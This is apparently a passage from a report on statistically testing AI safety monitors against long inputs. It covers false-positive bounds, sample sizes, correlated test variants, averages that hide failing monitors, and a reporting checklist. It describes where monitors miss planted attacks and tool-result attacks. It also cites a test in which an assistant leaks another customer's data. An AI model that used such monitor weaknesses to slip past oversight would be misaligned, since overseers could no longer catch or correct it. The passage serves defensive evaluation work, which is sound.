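Plotting recall against false-positive rate at every possible threshold distinguishes the two cases. Monitor A's curve is the same at both lengths, while monitor B's is lower on long inputs. The suspicion gap can't replace this curve because it compares only average scores. Each length needs its own curve, because pooling short and long inputs would make monitor A look worse than it is at either length.

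The curve is conclusive only if it is precise at the false-positive rates an operator would accept. A test with 100 harmless transcripts can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. The area under the curve, a common summary, is even less precise for this purpose because it averages over rates that no operator would use.

The monitor also has to give detailed scores, because one that answers only "true" or "false" produces a single point instead of a curve. Pramod and colleagues got finer scores from the models they ran themselves by averaging five answers. Even then, some monitors had no usable threshold. On attacks through tool results, the false-positive rate of the monitor that judged the intent of the tasks never fell below 63%.

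### How many transcripts the test needs

If a monitor raises no false alarms on $n$ independent harmless transcripts, the highest false-positive rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 transcripts, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 1%. If each transcript is a million tokens long, the monitor has to read 300 million tokens to establish even that limit. One false alarm among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

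*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful answers from AI models. The first two rows below use Kaur's sample sizes, and the third uses the false-positive rate that reviewers could handle in the earlier example of a million transcripts a day.

| False-positive rate to rule out | Harmless transcripts, with no false alarms | Tokens, at a million per transcript |
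|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | About 300 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 3 billion |
| 0.02% | About 15,000 | About 15 billion |

Comparing two monitors takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 independent cases per monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5%.

Once a monitor is running, real traffic can provide much of this evidence. Since nearly all inputs are harmless, the share of long inputs that the monitor flags is close to an upper limit on its false-positive rate. Measuring recall still requires planted attacks.

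Testing the same attacks at each length gives a more precise measure of how recall changes. Suppose a monitor catches 180 of 200 attacks in short text and 160 of 200 in long text, a fall of 10 percentage points. If the two sets of attacks were unrelated, the margin of error on that fall would be about 7 points. If they are the same attacks, and in long text the monitor misses 24 that it caught in short text but catches 4 that it missed, the margin is about 5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions.

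### Why variants of one transcript aren't independent

A tester could easily produce 300 harmless transcripts by rearranging a few originals, but they would cover only the kinds of work in those originals. If one user's coding sessions never trigger the monitor, 300 versions of a single session would mostly give the same result, and the tester would learn little about whether the monitor wrongly flags another user whose work involves security tools.

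Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If each original has $m$ variants and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With 300 transcripts made from 12 originals, $m$ is 25. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample to 88, so a test with no false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above roughly 3%. If all variants of an original always get the same verdict, the effective sample is 12 and the limit rises to 22%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large. When a test produces no false alarms, however, the verdicts contain no information about $\rho$, so the safest choice is to count only the originals.

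The effect is often large. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Monitor tests can contain groups like these too. Chen and colleagues' 2,200 unsafe texts at each length form 1,100 pairs, each with the same needle in two kinds of filler.

*evalci* (2026) describes model-comparison software that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related test cases. For a monitor, a group would be one original transcript with all its lengths, positions and variants. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error formulas can fail on small test sets, even with a correction for groups. A few dozen original transcripts may therefore be too few for a reliable margin of error.

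### What an average over monitors hides

More transcripts won't help if the tester averages results from monitors that behave differently. In *The Oversight Gap*, an assistant gave a customer a personal detail halfway through a session, and the monitor had to decide whether the detail came from another customer's data. The monitor also received a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and was instructed to block the answer if the detail differed between the runs.

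As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, only two of the seven models tested lost accuracy, by up to 39 points. Both were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

If two of seven monitors each lose 39 points and the other five stay level, the average falls by only 11 points. If the other five each gain 9 points, the largest improvement in the study, the average falls by less than 5. An operator who saw only the average might accept the loss as small, even though two of the monitors had almost stopped working. Seven models are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that an operator has to test the monitor it plans to use, and test it again after replacing the model.

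### What a credible accuracy claim must report

Medicine has had a reporting standard for diagnostic tests, STARD, since 2003. The 2015 version has 30 items, including the cut-off for a positive result, the handling of missing data, and confidence intervals, according to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*. A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting, though. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles in a radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained how the researchers had handled unclear results or chosen the sample size. Both omissions would be just as serious in a test of a monitor. The table adapts STARD's requirements to long inputs.

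| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Exact model, instructions, input limit, and rule for combining scores |
| Lengths | Token counts tested, beside the median, 99th percentile and maximum of real inputs |
| Accuracy | Recall and false-positive rate at each length, with confidence intervals |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to set it, and whether it changes with length |
| Harm | Results by type and position, including harm spread over many steps |
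| Harmless inputs | How the twins differ from the harmful versions, and results on ordinary long work |
| Text source | Natural or padded, and the source and share of any padding |
| Missing verdicts | Truncated inputs, refusals and unreadable answers, counted separately |
| Sample size | Number of independent originals as well as the total number of variants |
| Timing | For agents, how often the first flag came before the harm was complete |
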